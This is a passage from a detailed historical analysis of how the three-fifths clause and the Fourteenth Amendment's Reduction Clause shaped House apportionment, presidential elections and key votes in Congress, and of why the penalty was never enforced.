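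Rosin also thinks that a Congress limited to 1:27,000 would have moved to 1:28,000 to reduce the remainders. That change would have turned a narrow Adams win into a narrow Jefferson win. Jefferson's win, though, would have depended on a few voters in Maryland, where he carries one district by 1,054 votes to 1,045 in the nine-elector map Rosin uses. If five Jefferson voters there had switched, Adams would have won by 71 to 70 at 1:28,000 and by 68 to 66 at 1:29,000.

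The winner is also uncertain if the House is kept at 105 members before Tennessee's admission. Mark Weston, in a 2016 book on the Electoral College, has Adams winning 70 to 68. Rosin gets the same score if Jefferson takes five of Maryland's nine electors, and a 69–69 tie if he takes six, which Rosin considers more likely.

Adams still comes out ahead more often than Jefferson, and most of Jefferson's wins are by a single vote. So the Federalists were probably right that the clause decided the election, but the arithmetic does not prove it. The dispute is over whether the clause helped Jefferson by more than his margin in this election. Rosin does not dispute that it helped the South in every presidential election.

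None of this shows that more Americans wanted Adams. Wills says that Adams would have won on "real votes alone," but in most states the legislature chose the electors, so there was no national popular vote. Jefferson would have won one, according to two large histories of the period that Rosin cites. Several states also changed their method of choosing electors shortly before the election, and on balance the changes helped Adams.

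### How the clause may have helped John Quincy Adams in 1824

John Quincy Adams wrote in an 1820 diary entry that "slave representation has governed the Union." Four years later, he may have become president because of it. Humes, Swift and colleagues (2002) suggested this in *Representation Of The Antebellum South In The House Of Representatives*, though Rosin, who credits them with the idea, says they gave little argument for it.

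Four candidates won electoral votes in 1824. Andrew Jackson had 99, Adams 84, William Crawford of Georgia 41 and Henry Clay of Kentucky 37. Nobody had a majority, so the House had to choose among the top three, with one vote for each state's delegation. Clay, who was Speaker of the House and had planned on winning there, was excluded because he finished four votes behind Crawford.

Crawford's support came mainly from Virginia and Georgia, which had 33 electors between them and very large enslaved populations. Clay's came from Kentucky, Ohio and Missouri, and Ohio had no slavery. Leaving enslaved people out of the count therefore takes many more votes from Crawford than from Clay. At the actual ratio of one House seat per 40,000 people counted, Rosin estimates 35 votes for Clay and 32 for Crawford. At one per 36,000, which keeps the House at its actual size, the estimate is 39 for Clay and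 36 for Crawford.

Rosin tested every ratio from 1:30,000 to 1:50,000, and Clay finished ahead of Crawford each time, by one to four votes. Where a state's choice was uncertain, Rosin resolved it in Crawford's favor. In Maine, for example, Rosin gave Crawford an elector whenever someone could have drawn a district around the few towns near Portland that favored him. The 1824 result is therefore much firmer than the one for 1800, where the winner changes with the ratio.

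It is harder to predict what the House would then have done. In the real vote, Adams won on the first ballot with 13 of the 24 states, the minimum he needed, and Clay had helped deliver seven of them. Kentucky, Missouri and Ohio would surely have voted for Clay if they could, and without them Adams would have had ten states, three short of a majority.

Clay's biographer Robert Remini wrote that Clay would then have been elected "unquestionably." But before learning the final count, Clay told a friend that even if he came in third, he would enter the House so crippled that nobody could expect him to win. Rosin thinks that Adams, Clay or Jackson might have won, or that the House might have deadlocked and left the new vice president, John C. Calhoun, acting as president. So the clause very likely kept Clay off the list, and it may have made Adams president. If it did, the extra votes of the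 slave states kept Clay, a slaveholder, out of the office and gave it to the strongest opponent of slavery to hold it before Lincoln.

Other claims about this election are weaker. Wills reports that the historian Paul Finkelman suggests the clause may have cost Adams an outright majority, but in Rosin's estimates Adams never gets more than about 35 percent of the electoral vote. The historian Robert Pierce Forbes calculates that Adams would have beaten Jackson by 83 to 77 without the clause. However, he takes 22 of the 23 lost votes from Jackson and none from Crawford or Clay, who together had won 53 votes in slave states. When Rosin spreads the losses over all four candidates, Jackson stays narrowly ahead.

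### Votes in Congress

Wills lists House decisions that would have gone the other way without the clause, including those on slavery in Missouri, Jackson's policy of removing Native Americans from their lands in the Southeast, the 1840 gag rule against antislavery petitions, and the Kansas-Nebraska Act. Rael also names the Indian Removal Act of 1830 and adds that the clause changed the result of more than 55 percent of the roll calls in the Congress of 1799–1801. Neither shows the calculation, and Rael attributes the 55 percent figure only to "scholars."

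If the South loses g seats and the House shrinks by the same number, the margin in favor of a measure falls by g(2p − 1), where p is the share of southern members who voted yes. If the House stays the same size and s seats move from the South to the North, the margin falls by 2s(p − q), where q is the share of northern members who voted yes. A measure is vulnerable if it passed narrowly and the two regions voted very differently.

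On March 1, 1820, the House voted 91 to 82 to admit Missouri on condition that it gradually end slavery. The next day it gave way to the Senate and voted 90 to 87 to accept Missouri as a slave state. Richards's figures for that decade give the South 17 extra seats from the three-fifths clause. If all 17 members voted to allow slavery in Missouri, removing their votes makes the result 73 to 87. In a House of unchanged size, moving two seats from the South to the North would probably have been enough to reverse the result.

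However, the extra seats were not enough by themselves. The slave states held only about 80 seats, so around ten northern members must have voted with them. If those northerners had voted the other way, slavery would have lost the vote even with the clause. A different House vote would also not have kept slavery out of Missouri, contrary to what Wills says, because the Senate had already agreed to admit Missouri as a slave state. The clause had no effect in the Senate, since every state has two senators. The result would probably have been a deadlock, with Missouri remaining a territory for some time longer.

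Hylton argues that the clause made no difference to Missouri. Counting enslaved people in full would have given the South ten or eleven more members, enough to defeat the antislavery bill on March 1 by a vote or two. Hylton contends that more northerners would then have turned up, because 32 of the 39 members who did not vote came from the North. But as a reader pointed out under the article, the House had 186 members at the time, so only 13 were absent. Hylton had apparently used the size of the House after the next census. With so few absent, a full count might well have defeated the bill.

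The North had a majority of seats on March 2 and still lost the vote. This undercuts Hylton's other argument, that the antislavery bill would have passed under any formula because the North had a majority under all of them.

The Indian Removal Act passed the House by only four or five votes. The clause was worth about 22 seats in the 1820s, assuming the same apportionment ratio, and nearly all of them were southern. Without those seats, the bill would have failed if more than about 62 percent of the members who held them had voted for it. Indian removal was far more popular in the South than in the North, so Wills and Rael are probably right that the bill would have failed. The case is less certain for the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which opened two western territories to slavery if their settlers wanted it. It passed by 113 to 100, when the clause was worth about 20 seats, so losing those seats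 would have defeated it only if more than four-fifths of the members who held them had voted for it.

The claim is weakest for another item on Wills's list, the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in the land taken from Mexico. The House passed it in 1846 and 1847, even with the extra southern members voting, but the Senate never did.

All these calculations assume that everything else stays the same, including which bills come up and who attends. That assumption is harder to believe the longer the clause had been in force. By 1854 it had shaped thirty Congresses, and probably some of the party leaders who decided what reached the floor.

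Richards thinks the clause mattered most inside the parties, before any vote in Congress. In the early republic, a party's members of Congress met in a caucus to pick its candidate for president. If a caucus had 34 southerners and 26 northerners, and 10 of the southerners owed their seats to the clause, then without it the northerners would lead by 26 to 24. The same ten seats might change nothing in the full House. Wills adds that slaveholders held the presidency for 50 of the 62 years from Washington's election to 1850, and the Speaker's chair for 41. Those totals fit Richards's argument, but northern voters' liking for Virginians could also explain them.

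### The same fight inside the slave states

Madison admitted in 1788 that the slave states did not count enslaved people when they apportioned their own legislatures, but some began to over the following decades. Georgia used the three-fifths count for its lower house, and North Carolina did the same from 1835. Louisiana switched to counting enslaved people in full in 1852. South Carolina apportioned half its lower-house seats by white population and half by taxes paid, which favored the rich plantation districts. Alabama and Mississippi counted only white inhabitants.

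The longest argument took place in Virginia. Planters east of the Blue Ridge held most of the state's enslaved people, and the small farmers to the west held few. Each county sent two delegates to the lower house whatever its size, and the east had more counties. When a convention met in Richmond in October 1829 to write a new state constitution, westerners asked for seats in proportion to white population. Easterners wanted either the three-fifths count or a formula they called the mixed basis, which combined white population with taxes. Since enslaved people were taxed as property, the mixed basis gave their owners more representation without counting the enslaved people themselves.

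In the 1830 census, the west had about 319,000 white residents and 53,000 enslaved people, and the east had 376,000 and 416,000. Leaving aside the few free Black residents, the west's fair share of a 134-member house depended on who was counted, as follows.

| Population base | West's share | West's seats out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| White residents only | 46% | 61 or 62 |
| Three-fifths count | 36% | 48 |
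| Full count | 32% | 43 |
| Actual result in 1830 | 42% | 56 |

Abel Upshur, a judge and delegate from the Eastern Shore, openly argued that a government should answer to a majority of interests as well as a majority of people, since those with the most property had the most to lose. The eastern delegates particularly feared that western legislators would tax enslaved people heavily to pay for western roads and canals. Southerners had made the same argument for protecting property to the North in Philadelphia in 1787. Westerners now replied as northerners had, that owning people should not give anyone a larger share of the government. Madison, a delegate at 78, again recommended the three-fifths count as a compromise.

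The two sides were so evenly matched that one key vote split 49 to 47. The convention finally assigned a fixed number of seats to each of four regions, without adopting any principle for dividing them. This gave the west more seats than the three-fifths count would have, but fewer than counting only white residents would have. Most western voters opposed the new constitution, but eastern votes were enough to pass it.

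The blog post *congressional history fields of blood* (2021) reprints a passage in which the legal scholar Akhil Amar describes a similar bias in slave states' congressional seats. Nothing in the original Constitution required a state to draw equal districts, and Amar says that many slave states drew theirs to favor the regions with the most slaveholding. Even equal districts would have favored those regions if the legislature measured size by the three-fifths count. In Virginia, an eastern district drawn that way would have had only about two-thirds as many white residents as a western one. The clause would then have helped eastern planters twice, by giving Virginia more seats and by giving their region a larger share of those seats.

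Virginia's constitution of 1851 apportioned the lower house by white population, as westerners had wanted, and gave them a majority there. The east kept control of the state senate and secured a constitutional limit on taxes on enslaved people. The state could not tax enslaved children under twelve, and could tax an older enslaved person no more than it taxed $300 worth of land, although many were sold for several times that amount.

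## The penalty for denying the vote in Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865, which ended the three-fifths count. About four million former slaves would now count in full when House seats were divided among the states. But no former slave state let Black men vote, so white voters there would fill all the seats that the Black population added. The defeated Confederate states were therefore about to gain power in Congress.

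In January 1866 Roscoe Conkling, a Republican congressman from New York, presented a table of the gain. The historian Benjamin Kendrick (1914), in *The Journal of the Joint Committee of Fifteen on Reconstruction*, gives Conkling's totals for the fifteen states that had allowed slavery before the war. They would have had 65 seats if only white residents counted, they had 85 under the existing apportionment, and they would have 94 once everyone counted. So emancipation was worth nine more seats, on top of the twenty that came from counting enslaved people at three-fifths. (Kendrick's own text says "about a dozen" more, which Conkling's totals don't support.)

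Conkling also said that 127,000 white people in New York had one vote in the House, while the same number in Mississippi would have three. That would be true of a state with two Black residents for every white one. The 1860 census found about five Black residents for every four white ones in Mississippi, so the correct figure was a little over two votes.

Conkling argued that the masters' extra share of power had rested on slavery and could not continue without it. Logically, he said, that power should pass to the freedmen. But the southern states said the freedmen were unfit to use it, so he called it "a power without a rightful owner" and argued that the whole nation should take it back. From this he drew the principle that people with no political existence should not add to anyone's representation. He did not apply it to white women and children, who also could not vote but whom every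 state would continue to count.

Democrats answered with virtual representation. Senator Reverdy Johnson of Maryland pointed out that a tax of three cents a pound on cotton would hurt a Black farm laborer in Georgia as much as his white employer, so a member who fought the tax would serve both. By Dulany's test, this argument is fair for the cotton tax but fails for the laws that southern legislatures were then passing to deny Black people equal civil rights, since no white voter would be affected by them.

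### Counting only voters

Congress sent the problem to a joint committee of twelve Republicans and three Democrats. Its leading House member, Thaddeus Stevens of Pennsylvania, wanted to remake the South thoroughly. On January 9, 1866, he proposed apportioning representatives by each state's number of "legal voters." A state that barred half its men from voting would automatically lose half its weight in apportionment, without anyone having to investigate why those men could not vote.

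Stevens's draft defined legal voters as citizens aged 21 or over. Conkling had the committee insert the word "male." Without it, a state could have roughly doubled its count by giving women the vote.

New Englanders disliked basing representation on the number of voters. James G. Blaine of Maine said that their states had fewer voters for their population than the states farther west, because more men than women had moved west and because New England generally required voters to pass some test of education. Suppose two states have 1,200,000 people each, but one has 240,000 voters because many of its young men have left, and the other has 300,000. Counting voters gives the second state 25 percent more representation than the first. *The Nation* added that states would compete to add voters, which would degrade the vote.

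Conkling replied that by his table New England would not lose a single seat. But on January 12 the committee rejected apportionment by voters 8 to 6, and Conkling himself now voted against it. Senator John Sherman revived the idea in May, proposing to apportion seats by male voters and direct taxes by property, but the final amendment did not include his proposal.

### Why Congress did not simply require Black suffrage

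On January 20 a subcommittee offered two alternatives. One would have voided every state law that made racial distinctions in political or civil rights. The other let states make such distinctions but reduced their representation if they did. The committee chose the second by 11 to 3, with its chairman, William Pitt Fessenden of Maine, among the three opposed. The *Legislative History of Fifteenth Amendment* describes the first as a direct guarantee and the second as coercion by "minatory inducements," meaning threats.

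The main difficulty was ratification. An amendment needed three-quarters of the states, and only six then allowed Black men to vote. Several northern states had repeatedly voted down Black suffrage. Kendrick gives a second reason, which Republicans did not mention openly. If Congress banned racial tests but left white southern governments to run the elections, few Black votes would reach the Republican Party. Kendrick wrote under the guidance of William Dunning, whose school of historians was hostile to Reconstruction, so his readings of Republican motives need some caution. But Republicans did have reason to doubt that white officials would run fair elections.

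Some Republicans thought no amendment was necessary. Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts held that Congress could already enfranchise the freedmen by an ordinary resolution, and that a penalty would concede that the states had a right to disfranchise them, which he denied. Fessenden, now defending the penalty, replied that it left the states' rights unchanged and punished the abuse of a power they had always used. He hoped it would lead them to build schools and educate Black citizens until they were, in his view, fit to vote.

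The guarantee nearly returned in April. Robert Dale Owen, a reformer from Indiana, persuaded the committee to adopt a plan that banned racial tests for voting from July 4, 1876, and until then barred states from counting any race they discriminated against in voting. The committee delayed its report because Fessenden was ill with a mild form of smallpox. Meanwhile, Republican members from New York, Illinois and Indiana held caucuses and decided they did not want to run for reelection on Black suffrage in any form. On April 28 Stevens himself moved to strike out the guarantee, and the motion passed 12 to 2.

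Owen recalled Stevens saying afterward, "Damn the varioloid! It changed the whole policy of the country." Stevens probably overstated the disease's effect. The committee had voted only 7 to 6 to send the plan to Congress, and it reversed itself the same day. If Congress had passed the plan, the northern states would still have had to ratify it.

### From a racial penalty to a general one

The committee's first proposed penalty, from January, would have excluded everyone of a race from a state's count if the state denied or abridged the vote "on account of race or color." The House passed it on January 31, but Sumner called it a compromise of human rights and brought enough Republicans with him to defeat it in the Senate on March 9.

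An earlier draft, which penalized states only for denying the vote because of race, had a serious loophole. Conkling said a state could restrict voting however it liked without losing seats, as long as the terms were "impartial as to all." A literacy test met that description on paper in the South, where slavery had kept most Black adults from learning to read. In *Citizens for Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau*, the federal appeals judge Robert Wilkins (2024) cites the legal scholar Arthur Bonfield's explanation that Congress left race out of the final wording to stop states from evading the penalty through tests of education or property.

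Senator George Williams of Oregon proposed the replacement on April 28, and the committee adopted it by 12 to 3. It applied when a state denied the vote to male citizens of any race for any reason except rebellion or other crime, and it cut the state's count in proportion. All three New Englanders on the committee voted for it. Stevens voted against it and told the House in May that it was not as good as the January version. Senator Jacob Howard of Michigan, who had also voted against it, defended it in the Senate as an improvement because it would operate uniformly across the Union.

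The final wording covers elections for presidential electors, members of Congress, state legislators, and a state's executive and judicial officers. Congress passed the amendment in June 1866, and the states ratified it in 1868.

### How the reduction works

The Reduction Clause, as lawyers now call this part of Section 2, can be followed as a procedure.

1. Count all persons in the state, except "Indians not taxed." Call this P.
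2. Count the male citizens aged 21 or over. Call this M.
3. Count the men within M whose right to vote the state denies or abridges for any reason other than rebellion or crime. Call this D.
4. Reduce the whole of P by the fraction D/M.

The state's base is therefore

B = P × (1 − D/M)

A hypothetical state has 1,200,000 people, 600,000 of them Black. Half of its 260,000 adult male citizens are Black, and it bars all the Black men and none of the white men from voting, so D/M is one-half. The table shows the state's base under four rules, with seats calculated at Conkling's figure of 127,000 people per seat.

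| Rule | Base | Seats, before rounding | People counted per actual voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fifths count | 600,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Three-fifths count | 960,000 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Full count, no penalty | 1,200,000 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Full count with the penalty | 600,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The third row shows what the South stood to get in 1865. Senator Thomas Hendricks of Indiana, a Democrat, proposed going back to the rule in the second row for as long as Black people could not vote.

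The state has barred 130,000 men, but the penalty removes 600,000 people from its count because the clause applies the fraction to the entire population. P includes women, children and foreigners, so the penalty removes half of them along with half of the men. For each man it bars, the state loses P/M people from its count, about 4.6 in this example. The national figure was close to this, since the 1870 census reported 8,314,805 adult male citizens in a population of about 38.6 million. At Conkling's ratio, a state would have lost a seat for roughly every 27,000 men it kept from voting.

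A milder rule could have subtracted only the men barred from voting. The state would then have kept a base of 1,070,000, more than it had under slavery, and its white voters would still have chosen representatives for nearly all the Black women and children.

The penalty matches the no-fifths count in this example only because Black men make up the same share of adult male citizens as Black people do of the population, and because the state bars no white men from voting. If the state also barred 26,000 poor white men, the no-fifths base would stay at 600,000, but the base under the penalty would fall to 480,000.

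The January version would have treated the same state quite differently if it let some Black men vote.

| What the state does | January version | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bars all Black men by race | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Bars half of Black men by race | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| Bars the same number with a race-neutral literacy test | 1,200,000 | 900,000 |
| Lets all adult male citizens vote | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |

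Under the January version, a state that enfranchised half its Black men would have gained no representation until it enfranchised the rest, and it could have escaped the penalty completely by rewriting its law as a literacy test. Under the final clause, the penalty shrinks with each extension of the vote and applies regardless of how the state words its test. Howard therefore had a stronger argument than Stevens, at least about how the two versions would work.

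There is also a simple relation between the final clause and the voter base that New England had blocked. If nobody is barred for rebellion or crime, the number of voters V is M − D, and the formula can be rewritten as

B = V × (P/M)

The clause multiplies a state's number of voters by its number of people per adult male citizen. A state whose young men have gone west has fewer voters, but it also has a smaller M and so a larger multiplier, which cancels the loss. This met the first half of Blaine's complaint but not the second, because a man who failed a New England literacy test now counted against his state just as a barred freedman did in the South.

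### What a state could still do

Dividing both sides by V gives B/V = P/M, which does not depend on D. Each remaining vote therefore carries the same national weight however many men a state bars. The clause removes the extra weight that the remaining voters would otherwise gain from disfranchisement. Despite its common name, the Penalty Clause, it does not reduce their weight below what it would be under universal male suffrage.

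The pressure to let Black men vote was therefore uneven, and it was weakest in the states where the most people stood to gain the vote. Suppose white and Black voters support different parties. Where white voters are a clear majority, they can win most of the seats even if Black men vote, so barring them shrinks the state's delegation for little benefit. Where Black voters would be the majority, white voters who bar them choose the whole of a smaller delegation, while letting them vote may mean losing most of the seats and the governorship too. Owen had reminded Stevens that Black residents outnumbered white ones in South Carolina and Mississippi and came close to it in Louisiana, Alabama, Georgia and Florida.

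The clause also left white voters with other kinds of power. A state that accepted the reduction kept both its senators, as Stevens complained to Owen, and the two electoral votes that go with them. Its white voters kept control of its courts, taxes and labor laws. *The Nation* had said of the January version that the South would lose a few delegates and Black southerners would be no nearer to having rights. Most of that criticism also applies to Section 2, although the amendment's first section did promise Black southerners equal protection of the laws.

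In January, the committee had also dropped the words "and direct taxes" from the penalty. Under the original draft, a state that lost representation would also have owed a smaller share of any direct tax. Democrats objected that Black southerners would now count toward a state's share of the tax but not toward its seats. The objection was logically sound, but it concerned little money because earlier Congresses had rarely levied such taxes.

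### Women and convicts

Every state barred women from voting, and Section 2 did not penalize them for it. Women counted toward a state's population base, but the word "male" excluded them from both numbers used to calculate the penalty. Elizabeth Cady Stanton, Susan B. Anthony and others petitioned Congress to forbid states to deny the vote on grounds of sex, and later asked that it at least raise no new barrier against women. James Brooks, a Democrat from New York, presented their petition, and a motion proposed removing all women from the count of any state that did not let them vote. Kendrick is surely right that Democrats did this mainly to embarrass Republicans. The motion was still a fair test of Conkling's principle, but Republicans had a practical reason to refuse it. Removing women everywhere would have changed the states' shares only where the numbers of men and women were unequal,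 and New England would have been among the losers.

The exception for rebellion protected Republican governments in the border states and Tennessee, which had taken the vote from former Confederates. In Tennessee, the ban lasted five years for ordinary soldiers and sympathizers and fifteen for officials and officers. Hendricks asked why the loyal minority in such states should elect full delegations on behalf of everyone else if people without votes should not be represented. The only justification in the clause is that the excluded men had rebelled.

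The words "or other crime" stayed relevant for longer. A man barred because of a conviction is counted in P and M but not in D, so barring him does not reduce the state's base. In the example above, suppose the state convicts 26,000 of the 130,000 Black men it already bars, and bars them for that reason instead. D falls to 104,000 and the base rises from 600,000 to 720,000. Letting those 26,000 men vote would have raised the base by the same amount, so by convicting men instead of letting them vote, a state could regain seats without giving up any control.

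The Supreme Court has also relied on the exception in a case unrelated to apportionment. In *Richardson v. Ramirez* (1974), it upheld a state law that barred people with felony convictions from voting even after they had served their sentences. According to Wiki Law School's *Constitutional Law Treatise Table of Contents*, the Court reasoned that because Section 2 implicitly approves of such bans, the equal protection guarantee in the same amendment does not apply to them. The Court therefore did not weigh the state's reasons for the law.

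### How later amendments changed the reading

The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 prohibited denying the vote because of race, which Section 2 had only penalized. The two rules overlap but do not conflict, since a state that breaks the prohibition is still subject to the reduction in representation. Section 2 also covers voting tests unrelated to race, so the Fifteenth Amendment did not make it redundant. Congress has never reduced a state's seats under Section 2.

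The Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote in 1920, and the Twenty-sixth lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. Neither rewrote Section 2, which still refers to male citizens aged 21 or older. Read literally, Section 2 would let a state unlawfully bar women from voting without losing any seats. Wilkins, writing for the court, instead adopted a reading from Justice Alito's opinion in the Texas case on the population base. Under that reading, the later amendments supersede Section 2's limits on sex and age, and the clause covers everyone now eligible to vote.

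That reading makes M much larger, which reduces the penalty for each denial. In *Citizens for Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau*, an earlier ruling in the same case, the federal judge Justin Walker (2023) gives the example of a state with 100 people, 80 of them citizens old enough to vote. If the state wrongly bars eight of those citizens from voting, it loses a tenth of its base, or ten people. That is 1.25 people for each citizen barred, compared with about 4.6 for each man in 1870.

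## Why the penalty has never been applied

### The census of 1870

The first chance to apply the Reduction Clause came with the 1870 census, which had to count each state's adult male citizens and how many of them the state kept from voting for reasons other than rebellion or crime.

A House committee under James Garfield of Ohio, the future president, began by reading every state's constitution and voting laws. *A Consideration of the History and Present Status of Section 2* (Zuckerman, 1961) reprints the findings. Sixteen states barred voters by race, eight had property or tax requirements, two had literacy tests, 24 excluded paupers or the insane, and 36 required a period of residence. Garfield said people had generally understood the clause to be about Black men, but its wording covered all of these rules. Nearly every northern state therefore risked the penalty, as the South did.

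The committee wanted to add two columns to the census form and have the secretary of the interior use the results to reduce each state's count. The House dropped the reduction in December 1869, at Garfield's own request. He did not want states to lose seats for ten years over racial voting bans that the Fifteenth Amendment, which was about to be ratified, would void. The Interior Department added the columns anyway, without instructions from Congress.

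The department told its marshals, who took the census, that many men never try to vote and so would not know whether they could. According to Wilkins, marshals were to mark every man whom state law excluded, as well as those whom officials had turned away at the polls. But MacNeill (2021), in *Reviving the Dead Letter*, quotes an instruction that, because the Fifteenth Amendment was now law, any denial of the vote on racial grounds was "merely an act of violence." The word "merely" suggests that marshals were to treat such a denial as a crime and leave it off the form, though MacNeill reads the instruction as a condemnation. If so, the census would have missed the threats and violence that kept many Black southerners from voting.

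The marshals reported 40,380 excluded men nationwide, about one in 200. The last column shows how many people the clause would have removed from each state's count.

| State | Adult male citizens | Reported as excluded | Share | People removed from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 43,996 | 2,835 | 6.4% | 14,000 |
| Missouri | 381,129 | 9,265 | 2.4% | 41,800 |
| Texas | 166,343 | 2,766 | 1.7% | 13,600 |
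| Massachusetts | 312,770 | 3,719 | 1.2% | 17,300 |
| Mississippi | 169,551 | 342 | 0.2% | 1,700 |
| Arkansas | 102,359 | 198 | 0.2% | 940 |
| Louisiana | 159,007 | 185 | 0.1% | 850 |

Almost nobody believed these figures. Two years earlier, Republican leaders in Louisiana had advised Black supporters to stay away from the polls, and many did. The numbers were implausible for the North too. Thirty-six states had residence rules, so every man there who had recently moved should have been in the column, and surely more than one man in 200 had moved recently.

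Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, told Congress that he gave the returns "but little credit." Francis Walker, the superintendent of the census, explained that whether a state had denied someone the vote was a mixed question of law and fact, which a marshal was not competent to decide. Walker did trust the count of adult male citizens, the denominator needed to calculate the penalty, but the census had no usable count of those denied the vote, the numerator.

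### What Congress did in 1872

Garfield admitted that the figures were imperfect but argued that the Constitution obliged Congress to use them. He calculated that Rhode Island and Arkansas would each lose a seat. Mississippi and Louisiana would have lost none. In a House of 280, each seat stood for 135,458 people, and a state got one more seat if it had about 78,000 people left over. Arkansas had 78,097 left over after three full seats. Its 198 excluded men would have reduced its count by about 940 people, enough for it to lose its fourth seat.

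Ulysses Mercur of Pennsylvania called the returns "utterly inaccurate." He said marshals should have recorded the reason each man gave for being unable to vote, so that Congress could judge which reasons counted. Congress ignored the column and apportioned 283 seats by total population, without ordering a better count.

The Senate then added a section to the apportionment law that promised future enforcement. It passed by 28 to 25 with almost no debate, and a congressman who supported it in the House said it "can do no harm." The drafters cited the wrong section of the Fourteenth Amendment, and Congress had to pass another bill to correct this.

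Zuckerman points out more serious defects. The law gave nobody the job of counting excluded voters. It also cut a state's number of seats, whereas the Constitution cuts the population count from which the seats are calculated. Under the law, a state with eight seats that excluded 5 percent of its men would lose four-tenths of a seat, with no rule for rounding. Congress did not provide for giving the lost seats to other states. The law is still in force, and no one has ever applied it.

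### Seats and electoral votes under Jim Crow

From 1890, southern states wrote new rules that kept nearly all Black men from voting without mentioning race, while the census continued to count Black residents in full. The rules included poll taxes, literacy tests, and grandfather clauses that exempted white men from the tests. Mississippi required voters to read or interpret its constitution, and a Pennsylvania congressman complained that part of it was in Latin.

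Two Republican bills suggest how many House seats were at stake. In 1904 Senator Thomas Platt of New York proposed taking 19 seats from the eleven former Confederate states, which then had 98 of the 386 seats in the House. Georgia would have lost three, six other states two each, and the remaining four one each. Two years later Representative Warren Keifer of Ohio proposed a cut of 37 seats. Keifer assumed that southern states had barred their entire Black population from voting. Platt did not explain how he reached his figures, so the true number is uncertain.

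The same states had 19 to 37 extra votes in the Electoral College. Platt's bill would have made the House smaller, as would some of the estimates for the three-fifths clause. If the House had stayed at 386 seats, the South would have had about 83, and the other states would have gained about 15. The article *One Difficulty…of a Serious Nature* calls it ironic that the outcome of the Civil War increased the racial inequality of the Electoral College.

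The extra votes may have decided the presidential election of 1916, when Woodrow Wilson beat Charles Evans Hughes by 277 electoral votes to 254. *The Five-Fifths Rule and the Unconstitutional Presidential Election of 1916* (Rosin, 2013) applies the penalty to the apportionment after the 1910 census and finds that Hughes would have won. The calculation uses the historian Morgan Kousser's estimates of how many southerners the states had disfranchised.

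Wilson carried the whole former Confederacy. If the penalty had removed southern seats without reassigning them, a loss of 24 would have been enough to elect Hughes, which is more than Platt's figure and well below Keifer's. If Congress had kept the House at 435, fewer would have been enough, because some of the seats would have gone to states that Hughes won. Rosin's conclusion is therefore plausible, though it depends on Kousser's estimates and on the South accepting the penalty. If southern states had let Black men vote instead, they would have kept their seats, but most of those new voters would probably have supported Hughes, a Republican.

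After the 1920 election, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) told Congress that it took about 11,000 votes to elect a representative in Georgia and 61,000 in New York. This comparison overstates the effect of exclusion. Many white southerners who could vote skipped the November election because the Democratic primary had already settled most contests.

The advantage still existed in 1957, when the Southern Regional Council, a civil rights group, estimated that about a quarter of the nearly five million Black adults in the former Confederate states were eligible to vote under existing conditions. In Mississippi the figure was 18,000 out of 497,350.

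### Attempts in Congress

Congress came closest to voting on enforcement in January 1901, when the House was dividing seats after the 1900 census. Edgar Crumpacker, an Indiana Republican, moved to send the bill back to committee with instructions to find out which states had denied men the vote. He tried to make the task manageable by separating denials from rules that keep elections honest. He said that a property requirement or a test of whether a voter could read Greek was a denial, but ordinary registration was not. The motion lost 136 to 94, although Republicans had a majority in the House.

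The Republican platform of 1904 promised to reduce the representation of states that had unconstitutionally limited the vote. The party won the presidency and both houses of Congress that year, but Platt's bill and then Keifer's died in committee. Keifer's would have been harder to apply than Platt's, because he wanted to count men kept from voting by private violence if the public tolerated it. Zuckerman thinks the amendment's history supports counting only exclusions for which a state is responsible.

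In December 1920 George Tinkham, a Massachusetts Republican, introduced a resolution for an inquiry and a new apportionment based on its findings. That month the NAACP brought the House census committee the names and registration numbers of 941 people whom officials had refused to let vote in Jacksonville, Florida, and photographs of Black voters who had stood in line all day without reaching the ballot box. It also presented evidence that white rioters had killed more than 30 Black people in Ocoee, Florida, around the time of the election. Southern committee members tried to stop the witnesses from testifying, and the committee took no action.

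The Commonhood of Negroes, a Black organization from Cambridge, Massachusetts, protested against Tinkham's plan because a state that gave up seats might then claim a legal right to keep Black citizens from voting. Charles Sumner had raised a similar objection in 1866. But the NAACP's files held far more press clippings reporting Black support for enforcement than opposition to it. Black southerners also seemed to have little to lose, since so few of them could vote anyway.

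Congress could not agree on an apportionment after the 1920 census until 1929. By then southern members wanted to stop counting foreigners, which would have taken seats from northern cities, and Tinkham was threatening them with the Reduction Clause in return. Congress adopted neither proposal. MacNeill's explanation is that Republicans hoped to win white southern votes, so their leaders were unwilling to offend the people the penalty would hurt.

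Senator Pat McNamara, a Michigan Democrat, tried again during the debate on the Civil Rights Act of 1957. He proposed a joint committee of nine members from each house that would calculate reductions after every congressional election. Its findings would take effect in thirty days unless both houses voted to reject them. Lyndon Johnson of Texas, the majority leader, did not support the plan, and the Republican leader thought it should be a separate bill. The Senate rejected McNamara's proposal by voice vote, and the separate bill died in committee.

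McNamara's plan would have given the committee only four months to examine the voting laws of every state. Zuckerman also feared that its members would make deals to leave one another's states alone.

### Early lawsuits

In 1945 a would-be congressional candidate named Saunders sued after Virginia refused to put him on the ballot. He argued that Virginia's poll tax abridged the right to vote, so the state had more seats than it was entitled to. A federal appeals court ruled that this was a political question for Congress to decide.

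A stranger attempt came from a man named Dennis, who had been convicted of ignoring a subpoena from the House Un-American Activities Committee. He argued that the Reduction Clause entitled Mississippi to no more than four of its seven seats, so that all its representatives, including committee member John Rankin, were "interlopers" and the committee had no legal power. In 1948 the appeals court in Washington called this "sheer nonsense."

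*Lampkin v. Connor* (1966) had more substance. Some of the plaintiffs were voters who said that other states' excess seats diluted their votes. Others said that poll taxes and registration rules kept them from voting. The plaintiffs asked the court to order the secretary of commerce to apply the clause in the 1970 census.

The same court found the first group's injury too speculative, since nobody knew what the next census would show. It found both groups' claims premature, because the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and a new amendment against poll taxes might soon solve the problem. But the judges added that it was also premature to conclude that Section 2 "does not mean what it appears to say."

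### Citizens for Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau

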